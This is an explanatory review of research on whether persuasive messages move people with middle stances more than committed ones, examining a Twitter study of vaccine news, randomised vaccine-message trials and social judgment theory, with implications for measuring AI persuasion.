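# Whether Persuasion Works Mainly on Moderates: Evidence from Vaccine News and What It Means for Measuring AI Persuasion

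## What a persuasion effect is, and who counts as a moderate

A persuasion effect is the change that a message causes in what people think or do. The message may be a news article, a campaign advert, a talk with a canvasser or a chat with an AI system. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of experiments with AI-written text, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. News fits that definition loosely, since a reporter may not intend to persuade anyone, but researchers measure its effects in much the same way as those of deliberate persuasion.

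Much of this research reports a single average effect. Researchers disagree about how that effect is distributed, and in particular about whether people in the middle of an issue move more than people who have already taken a side. The same average can come from a small shift in everyone or a large shift in a few, and the two can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a false story about the measles vaccine lowers parents' willingness to vaccinate by an average of 2 points on a 100-point scale. If every parent moves by 2 points, nearly all of them will still make the decision they would have made anyway. If one parent in ten moves by 20 points and the rest don't move at all, some of those who moved will probably skip the vaccine.

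Epidemiologists face a similar problem. In a population with no immunity, one person with a measles-like disease infects about 15 others. If 95% of people are protected, that number falls to 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, below one, so an outbreak should die out. This calculation assumes that unprotected people are scattered at random. In *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019) simulated populations of 100,000 with the same 95% protected and varied only how close together the unprotected people lived. The chance that one imported case would start an outbreak was 0% with no clustering and 23% with high clustering. The simulations modelled where people live, not their opinions, so they are only an analogy for persuasion, but they give a good reason to ask whose opinions changed as well as how far opinions moved on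 average.

### Average effects and subgroup effects

Each person has two possible outcomes: the opinion they would hold after seeing the message, Y(1), and the opinion they would hold without it, Y(0). The message's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because the same person cannot both see the message and not see it. But researchers can estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], by comparing people who received the message with comparable people who did not.

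A subgroup effect is the same average taken within one group: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where X is some characteristic that people had before the message and x is its value in that group. Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect, and *Causal Inference* (2025) gives the formula in this form. The characteristic that matters most here is prior stance, meaning a person's position on the specific issue before they see the message. If the effect differs in size between people with different prior stances, then prior stance is an effect modifier. (Many papers write "moderator" for this, a word that is far too easy to confuse with "moderate".)

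In an invented example, a thousand people rate their support for a vaccine from 0 to 100 and then read an article in its favour.

| Prior stance | People | Effect if everyone moves alike | Effect if only the middle moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 300 | +4 points | 0 |
| Middle | 400 | +4 points | +10 points |
| Supportive | 300 | +4 points | 0 |
| Average effect | 1,000 | +4 points | +4 points |

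In the last column, 400 people move by 10 points and the other 600 do not move, so the average shift is 4 points. The average would also be 4 if opponents moved by 10 points, people in the middle by 2.5 and supporters not at all. The average alone therefore doesn't show how much each group moved.

Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, drew eight graphs with the same average effect of 0.1 but different patterns of effects. In one of them, the effect is large in an intermediate zone and absent on either side. Their example is a medical treatment that does nothing for the healthiest patients, who do not need it, or for the sickest, for whom it comes too late. If moderates are the most persuadable people, the effects of persuasion would follow a similar pattern.

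An average effect is therefore specific to the audience in which it was measured. The same article might instead be shown to 100 opponents, 800 people in the middle and 100 supporters. If everyone moves by the same amount, the average is still 4 points. If only the middle moves, the average doubles to 8, even though the article and each person's susceptibility to it are the same.

A person either gets vaccinated or does not, so an average effect of 4 percentage points among 1,000 people means a net 40 more people vaccinated, not a slight change in everyone. The article could also have won over 60 people and put off 20. Gelman and his co-authors describe a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points, and they point out that such a drug would most naturally save a quarter of the patients and make no difference to the others. A similar issue arises with opinion scales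 when researchers count conversions, meaning people who cross from one side to the other. Someone who goes from 48 to 52 counts as a conversion, while someone who goes from 20 to 30 does not, despite moving more than twice as far.

Telling the patterns apart also takes a bigger study. Gelman and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that researchers need 16 times as many people to estimate a difference between subgroup effects as to estimate the average effect. If researchers split a sample in half and estimate the effect in each half, the difference between the two estimates has twice the standard error of the overall estimate. If the true difference is also half as large as the average effect, the standard error is four times as large relative to the difference. Standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so getting the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

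### Four meanings of "moderate"

In the simplest sense, a moderate is someone with a middle stance on the issue itself, such as a person who rates childhood vaccination near 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the vaccine research, the moderates are the vaccine-hesitant, people who are neither consistently for vaccination nor consistently against it. They need not be moderate about anything else. A conservative activist with firm views on taxes, immigration and his party's other issues may still be undecided about a flu vaccine for his children.

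Political scientists more often use "moderate" to mean someone near the middle of a left–right scale computed from answers to many policy questions. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) explains that quite different people can end up there. A genuine centrist might oppose raising the American federal minimum wage to $20 an hour and also oppose cutting it to $5. Another person might support higher taxes to fund Social Security (the public pension), want to repeal Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for older people) and oppose government regulation of business. Those strong views cancel out in the overall score. Respondents who are not paying attention and answer more or less at random also land in the middle.

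Fowler and his co-authors built a statistical model to sort these people by their patterns of answers, and they treat a large share of those in the middle as real centrists. In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) object that the model lets ideological voters fall anywhere on a line from left to right but gives all voters with genuine non-ideological views a single shared profile of answers. Suppose that profile fits people who are conservative on social questions and liberal on economic ones. People with the opposite views, liberal on social questions and conservative on economic ones, don't fit it, so the model tends to class them as ideological voters with scores near the middle. The objection looks sound, so persuasion researchers should not assume from a middling overall ideology score alone that someone is in the middle on vaccines or any other single issue.

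"Moderate" can also mean unsure. Certainty is a person's sense that their own attitude is clear and correct, and it is distinct from how extreme the attitude is. On a scale from −3 to +3, for example, a person can be quite certain of a nearly neutral rating or have little confidence in a rating of +3 (DeMarree, Petty and colleagues, *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*, 2020). A pharmacist who has read the trials of a new vaccine and concluded that the case is evenly balanced for healthy young adults is in the middle and certain. A student who heard one alarming story, answers "strongly against" and then admits she doesn't really know is at the extreme and uncertain. The student is not necessarily easier to persuade, because some persuasion techniques may work better on strongly held attitudes, according to *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review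 of research on what makes attitudes last.

Finally, "moderate" can mean having middling political knowledge. In *The nature and origins of mass opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller sorts people by political awareness, because it affects both how much of a message reaches them and how readily they accept it. Someone who catches the news a few times a week is moderately aware but may still fiercely oppose vaccine mandates, and a health-policy specialist who follows every development may be undecided about them.

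The term "moderate" is clearest when it refers only to someone with a middle prior stance on an issue, and the other three meanings are called centrist, uncertain and moderately aware. If people with a middle stance are also less sure of their views, or pay less attention to politics, then a researcher who sorts people by stance and finds a difference does not yet know whether stance caused it.

### Observational and randomised evidence

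In an observational study, researchers record what people chose to read and what they said or did afterwards. It is hard to tell what effect an article had, because people who pick it usually differed from other people before they opened it.

A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. Of 1,000 people, half distrust doctors. Among the distrustful, 400 read an article critical of a vaccine and 100 do not. Among the trusting, 100 read it and 400 do not. The article has no effect, so 60% of the distrustful and 10% of the trusting refuse the vaccine whether or not they read it. Among the 500 readers, 240 distrustful and 10 trusting people refuse, which is 50%. Among the 500 non-readers, 60 distrustful and 40 trusting people refuse, which is 20%. Simply comparing readers with non-readers would make it look as if the article increased refusal by 30 percentage points.

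Researchers can remove this false effect by adjusting for trust in doctors. They compare readers with non-readers among people who distrust doctors, do the same among people who trust them, and average the two differences, weighted by group size. In this example both differences are zero, so the average is too. Trust is a confounder, meaning that it influences both what people read and what they decide. Researchers can adjust only for confounders they have measured or for which they have a decent stand-in. If nobody had asked about trust, the false 30-point difference would have remained. Observational data is still attractive because it records what people really read, often for more people than most experiments can include.

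In a randomised experiment, people don't choose whether they see the message. In its basic form, researchers ask people for their stance, randomly assign each person to see the message or join a control group, and then ask again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in trust, education and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Suppose the message group's average rises from 40 to 47, while the control group's rises from 40 to 43. The effect is 4 points, not 7, because 3 points of the change would have happened anyway. Comparing the groups also accounts for regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme first answers to give less extreme ones the second time.

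AI experiments follow this plan closely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage-point scale, talked with a chatbot for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. In the group meant to be persuaded, the chatbot had instructions to argue for a set position using one of eight strategies picked at random. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had its comparison group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. In an active control like this one, both groups spend time talking to a machine, but only one hears an argument about the issue.

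Researchers used to worry about asking people for their stance twice. The first question might prime certain considerations, make people want to look consistent, or reveal the purpose of the study. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this across six studies and found that the results stayed much the same while precision rose substantially. They estimate that a study that needs about 1,000 people when it asks only afterwards would need 200 to 600 when it asks before and after. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a larger test with 13,163 American adults and found that asking first made effects look slightly smaller. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small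 bias.

The first measurement also shows who the moderates were before the message. Researchers cannot recover that from answers given afterwards, because the message may already have moved people from one group to another. But researchers randomly assign messages, not stances, so an experiment can show that an argument moved opponents by 6 points and supporters by 2 without showing whether the gap comes from their stance or from something that goes with it, such as age or certainty.

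### Three positions

Researchers have given three main answers to the question of who changes in response to persuasion. In *Media Bias Matters*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) conclude from an observational study of Twitter users that politically biased news shifts vaccine attitudes most among people with moderate stances and least among committed supporters and opponents. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction and by about the same amount. The third answer, from work on AI chatbots, is that conversation changes opinions most among opponents, who have the most room to change their minds, and changes actions most among supporters, who already agree and need only a push to act.

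That last answer depends on distinguishing opinion from action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people supported a petition and, separately, whether they signed it. Someone who supported the petition from the start has little room to change their opinion, but may still not have signed. Getting that person to sign is mobilisation, which a survey that measures only opinions will miss.

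## The case that the middle moves most, from vaccine news on Twitter

The claim that news moves moderates most comes from a study of a year of tweets about Covid-19 vaccines. Jiang and colleagues, a team of computer scientists, asked whether sharing a politically slanted article changes what people later tweet about vaccines, and whether the effect depends on what they tweeted before. They could not assign articles to people at random, so they tried to estimate the effect from records of what people chose to share.

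### The articles and the users

The team began with AllSides, a website that rates American news outlets by political leaning and presents three reports of the same story side by side, one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. They collected 732 of these triplets about Covid-19, searched Twitter for each article's web address, and downloaded the past tweets of people who had joined the discussion. This gave them 243 million tweets from 36,172 accounts.

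They then kept only stories about vaccines from June 2021 to June 2022 that had drawn at least 100 retweets and replies. They also dropped outlets that AllSides rates as merely leaning left or right, to compare clearly partisan outlets with centrist ones. Among users, they removed suspected bots, people outside the United States, and anyone who had not tweeted about Covid vaccines within seven days both before and after sharing an article. This left 250 triplets and 17,643 users. The triplets strengthen the design because all three outlets cover the same event, so a difference between people who shared the left-wing version and people who shared the centrist one is less likely to come from the event itself.

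Twitter's data does not show who read an article, so Jiang and colleagues count anyone who retweeted it or quoted it (shared it with a comment) as a reader. This misses people who read the article without sharing it, and it means that the "exposure" is already a public reaction. A keen supporter of vaccination might quote a right-wing article about side effects to ridicule it, and we wouldn't expect that to turn her against vaccines. If committed users often share the other side's articles to ridicule them, they will look harder to persuade than they are.

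The study compares the politics of outlets, not the message of each article. Two annotators labelled the articles as for vaccines, against them, mixed or neither, but the team did not use those labels to define what people had seen. So a favourable report on boosters from a right-leaning outlet counts as right-leaning news.

### How the study measured stance

The team needed a stance for each person before and after sharing an article. They took a language model that already had training on Covid-19 tweets, trained it further on three public collections of tweets with stance labels, and used it to mark every vaccine tweet as for (+1) or against (−1). There was no neutral option. The classifier got 84.5% of tweets right and reached an F1 score of 0.833. (F1 balances false alarms against misses, and a perfect classifier scores 1.)

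A user's stance is then the balance of these marks:

stance = (P − A) / (P + A)

Here P is the number of pro-vaccine tweets and A the number of anti-vaccine tweets. Someone with 18 pro-vaccine tweets and 2 anti-vaccine ones scores (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.8. Someone who posts only pro-vaccine tweets scores 1, and an even split gives 0. The index measures how consistently a person takes one side, not how strongly, so twenty mild pro-vaccine tweets score the same as twenty passionate ones.

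Jiang and colleagues calculated each user's index monthly and used it to sort users into three groups. The pro-vaccine group contains the 2,377 users whose monthly stance was always above 0.8, and the anti-vaccine group contains the 1,238 whose stance was always below −0.8. The vaccine-hesitant group contains the 10,428 users whose stance varied between those limits. The three groups total 14,043 users, and the team does not explain what happened to the other 3,600.

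The hesitant group in the middle is very wide, ranging from users whose vaccine tweets are 90% favourable (a score of 0.8) to users whose vaccine tweets are 90% unfavourable. A user with 17 tweets for vaccination and 3 against scores 0.7 and counts as hesitant, although most people would call her a supporter. The group makes up 74% of the users the team classified.

Surveys put fewer people in the middle than the 74% classed as hesitant on Twitter. In September 2020 Sahil Loomba and colleagues asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would accept a Covid vaccine. According to Dunning's news release for Imperial College London, *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, 54.1% of British respondents said "definitely" and 6% said "definitely not", leaving about 40% in between. In the United States the figures were 42.5% and 15%, leaving about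 43%. No vaccine was available yet, so uncertainty should have been high, and people who tweet about vaccines probably hold firmer views than the general public. The higher Twitter figure therefore suggests that the method put many committed people in the middle.

Classifier errors alone could cause this. Suppose a user posts 20 vaccine tweets a month, all of them favourable. Two misclassified tweets would put her score at exactly 0.8, so she can have at most one and still score above 0.8. If the classifier is right 84.5% of the time and its errors are independent, her chance of doing so in a given month is about 16%. The team also checked 500 tweets by hand and found better agreement, which works out to about 92% of tweets, though it had selected those tweets using keywords related to vaccine stance. Even at 92%, her chance is only about 52% in one month and 27% in two consecutive months.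 Someone who posts one favourable tweet a month needs only that tweet to be classified correctly. So people who tweet a lot about vaccines are more likely to be put in the hesitant group, whatever they think.

The topics of the tweets also suggest that some "hesitant" users may simply be people who talk about the pandemic in ways that this kind of model classifies poorly. The pro-vaccine group wrote mostly about accepting vaccines (46.5% of its vaccine tweets), and the anti-vaccine group wrote mostly about conspiracy theories (42.4%) and refusal (35.6%). The hesitant group's main topics were scientific arguments (36.0%) and politics (28.8%). A complaint about how a state legislature spends pandemic relief money has no clear stance on vaccines, but the classifier has to label it pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine.

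### Four comparisons and three ways to adjust

In every comparison, the people who shared centrist news serve as the control group. Jiang and colleagues set up four versions:

| Setting | Shared news from | Outcome that counts as a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left-leaning outlets | Stance moves toward vaccination |
| 2 | Left-leaning outlets | Stance moves away from vaccination |
| 3 | Right-leaning outlets | Stance moves toward vaccination |
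| 4 | Right-leaning outlets | Stance moves away from vaccination |

The outcome Y is 1 if the person's stance moved in the named direction and 0 if it did not change. The average effect is

E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

where T = 1 means sharing partisan news and T = 0 means sharing centrist news. The "do" marks a hypothetical intervention: what would happen if everyone shared the partisan article, as opposed to what happened among the people who chose to. Because Y is either 0 or 1, an effect of 0.1 means that 10 more people in every 100 changed in that direction.

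The paper does not make clear whether the researchers dropped people who moved away from vaccination or counted them as unchanged, or how far the index must shift to count as a change. Suppose that of 100 people who share left-leaning news, 30 move toward vaccination, 10 move away and 60 do not change. The share who moved toward vaccination is 33% if the 10 are dropped and 30% if they are counted as unchanged. The treatment of people who moved away matters most for the hesitant group, since its members are the ones who move in both directions.

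People who share partisan news differ from people who share centrist news. The team tried to adjust for this using each user's numbers of tweets, likes, followers and friends, the age of the account, whether it was verified, whether the user lived in a place that voted Republican in 2020, and how much of the user's output was about Covid vaccines. They also represented the content of each person's tweets from the week before exposure as a list of numbers. They then estimated the effect in three ways.

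Double machine learning uses these characteristics to predict how likely each user is to share the partisan article and how likely she is to change her stance. It then compares both predictions with what she did. If the model gives a user a 70% chance of sharing left-leaning news and a 20% chance of moving toward vaccination, and she does both, the differences are 30 and 80 percentage points. If people who share partisan news more than predicted also tend to change their stance more than predicted, the method attributes the link to the news.

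A causal forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits users by their characteristics, for example into old and new accounts and then into heavy and light tweeters, until the news seems to affect everyone in a branch similarly. The forest compares partisan and centrist sharers within each branch and averages the results over all trees.

The causal effect variational autoencoder, or CEVAE, is a neural network that tries to adjust for traits nobody recorded by inferring them from recorded characteristics. Twitter users rarely state their education in their profiles, for instance, but their tweets may contain evidence of it.

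For contrast, the team also ran a plain logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the shared news and adjusts for nothing.

### What Jiang and colleagues found

Under all three methods, left-leaning news moved people toward vaccination and right-leaning news moved them away from it, with left-leaning news having the larger effect overall. The unadjusted regression gave quite different results, and in setting 3 it even suggested that right-leaning news made people more favourable to vaccines. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that confounding badly distorts the unadjusted comparison.

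The estimated effects were larger in the hesitant group than in the pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine groups. The paper shows most of these effects only in a bar chart. Its text describes just one, the effect of left-leaning news on anti-vaccine users, which was around 0.1. The team calls this very small and concludes that such news is unlikely to turn opponents into supporters, or the reverse. It describes hesitant users as vulnerable to manipulation. These users tweeted mostly about scientific arguments and politics, where much is open to debate, so the team suggests that they could pick up information from both sides and their views might swing back and forth.

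An effect of 0.1 is small only compared with the effect on the hesitant group. Taken literally, it means that one in ten committed opponents moved toward vaccination after a left-leaning article but would not have done so after a centrist one. Most public health campaigns would be very pleased with that result. But the outcome counts any shift in the balance of someone's tweets, however slight, so the changes were probably much weaker than the figure suggests.

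The limits of the scale cannot explain why right-leaning news barely moved pro-vaccine users against vaccines. A user who already scores 1 cannot become more favourable, so left-leaning news could not register as an effect on her, but she can fall all the way to −1. Anti-vaccine users had just as much room to become more favourable, so the limits of the scale cannot explain their result either. The explanation must lie with the users themselves or with some other feature of the study.

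### Groups sorted by steadiness

One such feature is how the team formed its groups. It reasoned that hesitant people change their stance more often than others, so it put users with a steady stance in the committed groups and users with a varying stance in the middle. It then asked which group's stance changed most, an outcome that is nearly the same as the rule used to sort them.

How serious this problem is depends on which months were used to sort users. The formula in the paper counts tweets from before the exposure, and a caption describes the groups as pre-treatment. But the rule requires a user's monthly stance to be "always" above 0.8 or below −0.8, and the paper gives no cutoff date for those months. Users could also share several articles over the year, so the months before one article may come after another.

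Suppose the months after exposure do count when users are sorted into groups. A vaccine supporter shares a right-wing article in October and turns against vaccines in November. Her stance has not stayed above 0.8 throughout, so she is dropped from the pro-vaccine group. Only people who didn't change their minds remain in that group, so the measured effect of news on them will be close to zero, whatever the true effect is.

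If the sorting used only earlier months, the result can still be biased if people choose articles that suit the direction in which they are already moving. Unsteady people will stay unsteady, but that alone does not create an effect, because hesitant people who shared centrist articles are unsteady too, and the comparison subtracts their changes.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hesitant users, half are warming to vaccines, half are cooling, and articles have no effect on anyone. Of the 500 who are warming, 350 share left-leaning articles and 150 share centrist ones. Of the 500 who are cooling, 150 share left-leaning articles and 350 share centrist ones. In the following week, half of the warming users and a tenth of the cooling users tweet more favourably, whatever they shared. Among the 500 people who shared left-leaning news, 175 + 15 = 190 move toward vaccination, or 38%. Among the 500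 who shared centrist news, 75 + 35 = 110 do, or 22%. Left-leaning articles would appear to be 16 percentage points more effective than centrist ones, even though neither had any effect.

Few committed users are drifting in either direction, so they don't create this illusion. This kind of confounding would therefore create its largest false effects among the hesitant, where Jiang and colleagues found their largest effects. Adjusting for the previous week's tweets should help somewhat, but the adjustment would need to capture which way a person's views were heading, and a single week mostly shows where she stands.

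### Too few readers of the other side

About 91% of the news the anti-vaccine group shared was right-leaning, and about 75% of the news the pro-vaccine group shared was left-leaning, which limits the comparisons possible within each group. To estimate the effect of left-leaning news on anti-vaccine users, the team had to compare users who shared left-leaning articles with users who shared centrist ones, and these articles together made up only about 9% of the group's news.

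A rough calculation shows how little data that is. If each of the 1,238 anti-vaccine users had shared one article, about 110 of them would have shared something left-leaning or centrist. If those 110 were split into two equal groups and about a fifth changed their stance, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 15 percentage points either way. An estimate of 10 points would then be consistent with no effect or with an effect of 25 points. The real numbers will differ, since people could share several articles, but the estimate for anti-vaccine users is likely to be far less certain than the one for the 10,428 hesitant users, whose news was about 43% centrist and 35% left-leaning.

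Those 110 people would also be unusual. A committed opponent of vaccines who shares articles from left-wing outlets may be sharing them to argue with them, or may have different politics from most opponents, so her reaction is a poor guide to how a typical opponent would respond.

The error bars in the paper do not reflect any of this. The team ran each model ten times and used the spread of the results, which measures how much the fitting procedure varies but not how much the answer would change with a different sample of users. The reported significance tests only compare the estimation methods with each other. None tests whether the effect differs between hesitant and committed users, which is the claim at issue here.

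### Why agreement between the methods is weak evidence

Double machine learning, the causal forest and CEVAE gave similar estimates, so Jiang and colleagues infer that unmeasured confounders may have had limited influence. Their inference would be more convincing if the methods had used different data, but all three used the same profile data and the same week of tweets.

Suppose a hospital tells its staff to get vaccinated, and a nurse there, looking for reasons to feel comfortable about it, shares a reassuring article from a left-leaning outlet and tweets more favourably over the next few days. If nothing in her profile or recent tweets mentions the hospital's rule, all three methods will count the change as an effect of the article. CEVAE can reconstruct a hidden trait only if the trait has left traces in the data. The gap between these methods' estimates and the unadjusted regression's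 shows that the measured characteristics matter, but not whether unmeasured ones do too.

### Experiments that recorded stance first

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties. To test the claim about moderates, an experiment must assign vaccine news at random and report the results separately by prior vaccine stance. At least one experiment clearly does both. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,269 unvaccinated adults from six mainly English-speaking countries in June 2021. The survey platform already had most participants' answers to a question about Covid vaccines, so the researchers knew who was for, neutral or against without asking again and revealing the study's purpose.

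Each person saw three headlines. In the control group all three were true and had no bearing on vaccination. In the other groups, one was a fabricated headline about the vaccines. A favourable one reported that two doses greatly reduced the risk of lung cancer, and an unfavourable one hinted that a Pfizer whistleblower had died in suspicious circumstances. Participants then rated their intention to get vaccinated from 1 to 7:

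| Prior opinion of Covid vaccines | Control | Unfavourable headline | Favourable headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against (219 people) | 1.78 | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| Neutral (425 people) | 4.37 | 4.40 | 4.58 |
| For (573 people) | 6.60 | 6.64 | 6.65 |

The headlines had no significant effect, and neutral people did not move clearly more than the others. The favourable headline was associated with a rise of 0.21 points among neutral people and 0.23 among opponents. Supporters were already near the top of the scale and could hardly have risen. Neither neutral people nor supporters moved down after the unfavourable headline, which is the better test because both groups had plenty of room to fall.

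This is at most weak evidence against the idea that people in the middle are easier to persuade. A headline gives people very little news, and with only about 73 opponents and 142 neutral people in each condition, the study could have missed a half-point difference between the groups. The main report also doesn't include a test of whether prior opinion changed the size of the effect. In a later experiment, de Saint Laurent and colleagues showed some people the same fabricated headline twice, a few days apart. People who saw an unfavourable headline twice rated it as more accurate than those who saw it once (2.56 against 2.18 on a five-point scale), but the repetition did not make them less willing to get vaccinated. People's prior opinions of the vaccines explained far more of the variation in their intentions than anything they read.

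Loomba and colleagues showed misinformation from social media to 3,000 people each in Britain and the United States, and facts about the vaccines to another 1,000 in each country. Dunning reports that after seeing the misinformation, the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine fell by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States. She describes which demographic groups reacted most, but gives no effects by initial intention. Still, the "definitely" share can fall only if people who gave that answer change it. In Britain, at least 6.2 of the original 54.1 points were lost this way, or about one firm acceptor in nine. In the United States it was about one in seven. Some would have changed their answer anyway on being asked twice, and a step down from "definitely" may be small, but these results are some evidence against the idea that committed supporters can't be swayed.

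In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, Kuru, Stecula and colleagues (2021) showed 2,345 American adults either real television news clips about the 2019 measles outbreak or a clip about aspirin. A mother's story about her son's reaction to the measles vaccine had almost no effect on its own. An interview with the government scientist Anthony Fauci lowered the perceived risk of the vaccine by 0.17 points on a scale of about 1 to 4. The researchers measured participants' beliefs about vaccines but used them only as a statistical control, and their main results are averages over everyone.

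*The Resilience of Attitude Toward Vaccination* (Béchard, Gramaccia and colleagues, 2024) tested the closest match to the slanted news in the Twitter study. In the experiment, 525 English-speaking Canadians read an article about the side effects of Covid vaccines, written either to journalistic standards or with an ideological slant. Confidence in the vaccines was nearly the same for both versions. The slant made the information seem less settled, though less so to people who opposed vaccination. But the study measured attitudes to vaccination only after people had read the article, so it doesn't cleanly separate them by prior stance.

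Evidence is scarce partly because researchers have mostly looked at other characteristics. In *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, Leonforte, Nicosia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies, of which 26 were surveys at a single point in time and only 4 were randomised trials. They set out to examine social and demographic effect modifiers, such as age and education. Small effects are also hard to compare across groups without a very large sample, and the American Psychological Association, in its consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, judges the average effect of misinformation on people's intentions to be small.

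### Health messages give a different picture

Researchers have done better with public health information, in trials that don't involve news but do show whether people in the middle on vaccines are generally easier to move. Freeman, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of different types of written vaccination information on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, recruited nearly 19,000 British adults early in 2021. They first asked what each person would do if a vaccine were available at their doctor's surgery. Those who would get it were "willing", those who would delay or didn't know were "doubtful", and those who would avoid it for as long as possible or never get it were "strongly hesitant". Within each group, they randomly assigned people to read one of ten texts. The control text was a short official statement that the vaccines were safe and effective, and the other nine added to it.

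None of the added texts changed the views of the willing or of the doubtful, the middle group, who had room to move in either direction. Among the strongly hesitant, a text about the personal benefits of vaccination lowered hesitancy by 1.49 points on a scale from 7 to 35. This is the reverse of the pattern on Twitter, where the middle moved most, and the trial had a much stronger design. It did not test slanted or hostile messages, though, so the doubtful may still be easier to frighten off than to win over.

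By contrast, a French trial that Freeman and colleagues summarise tested a message about herd immunity, the protection that widespread vaccination gives to everyone. The message had no effect on people who refused vaccination outright, but slightly raised acceptance among the rest. The difference between the messages may explain the conflicting results. In the British trial, a text about personal benefits worked better on the strongly hesitant than texts about benefits to others. Opponents may respond only to some arguments, so which group moves most may depend partly on the message.

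*Greater Improvements in Vaccination Outcomes Among Black Young Adults With Vaccine-Resistant Attitudes* reports on a digital health programme in the American South. The researchers grouped participants by their initial attitudes as resistant, neutral or receptive. Three months later, the programme had lowered hesitancy scores by 0.40 points among the resistant and 0.36 among the neutral, with no significant change among the receptive. Its effect on whether people got vaccinated did not differ between the groups.

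## Why theory might expect a persuadable middle

Two older theories give reasons to expect that people in the middle are the easiest to persuade, though experiments with vaccine messages have not shown this consistently. In social judgment theory, from psychology, the middle is people with moderate stances. In John Zaller's model of public opinion, from political science, it is people with middling political awareness, who may hold any stance. A third approach, Bayesian updating, treats a message as evidence and lets us calculate how far each person's view should move.

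### Social judgment theory

The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out social judgment theory in a 1961 book, *Social Judgment*. In this theory, a person's attitude is a range of positions rather than a single point, and people judge a message by how far it lies from that range. In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* (1960), Sherif defines the latitude of acceptance as the position a person finds most acceptable plus any others they can accept. The latitude of rejection is the position they find most objectionable plus any others they object to. The latitude of noncommitment is made up of the positions they neither accept nor reject.

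If a message falls close to someone's latitude of acceptance, they tend to see it as nearer to their own view than it is, and it is more likely to influence them. Sherif calls this assimilation. *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, by Sherif, Taub and Hovland, gives the example of someone who expects peaceful atomic power within five years. If they hear that experts think it will take at least ten, they may revise their estimate to six or seven. If a message falls far outside the latitude of acceptance, people see it as more distant than it is, which is called contrast. The message irritates them and may leave them more entrenched.

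An extreme stance seems to widen the range of messages a person rejects. In the month before the American presidential election of 1956, Sherif and his collaborators gave 406 students nine statements about the candidates. These ranged from the view that a Republican victory was "absolutely essential" to the same view of a Democratic victory, and the middle statement was that it was hard to decide. Students marked which statements they could accept and which they objected to. The overwhelming majority of those with extreme positions rejected more statements than they accepted, while students near the middle showed no such strong tendency. In earlier research, students with strong attitudes had also rated neutral statements as closer to the opposing side, treating anyone not clearly on their own side as an opponent.

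Suppose a newspaper prints a forceful article in favour of vaccination. An opponent will probably reject it, while a supporter will accept it but already agrees with most of it, so has little room to change. A moderate is the most likely to be open to the article without already agreeing with it, so the theory predicts that moderates will change their views most.

But that prediction depends on the message. A milder article that only suggests asking a doctor about one vaccine may fall within what some opponents can accept, in which case it could shift their views too. Supporters can also find a message on their own side too extreme. In the 1956 study, more than half of the committed Republicans who chose the second most Republican statement did not endorse the most Republican one, and nearly a fifth rejected it.

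The theory is also vague about moderates. They tend to have the widest latitude of noncommitment, so many messages will fall within it. According to the textbook site A First Look, Sherif is unclear about how people judge such messages, and most interpreters assume that people take them as intended.

O. W. Markley made a more basic criticism in 1971. He argued that people with extreme positions reject more statements partly because more of the scale lies far from their own position. Suppose everyone rejects any statement more than three steps from their own. On a nine-step scale, someone at the end will reject five statements and someone in the middle will reject two, even though they are equally tolerant. Carolyn Sherif, in *Comment on Interpretation of latitude of rejection as an 'artifact'*, replied that the method never assumed equal steps, and that committed people reject just as broadly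 when they sort statements into categories they create themselves. She added that substantial numbers of people with moderate positions also reject five or more of the nine statements.

Her last point answers Markley well, but it weakens the case for a persuadable middle. If many moderates reject as much as extremists do, a moderate stance does not guarantee an open mind. *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* (1973), by Carolyn Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, describes a study of the 1966 Senate race in Texas in which many Democrats were undecided or lukewarm about both candidates. The politically active among them rejected nearly as many positions as extremists did, while the inactive rejected few and stayed noncommittal about the rest. The paper attributes the difference to involvement, meaning how closely an issue is tied to a person's sense of self.

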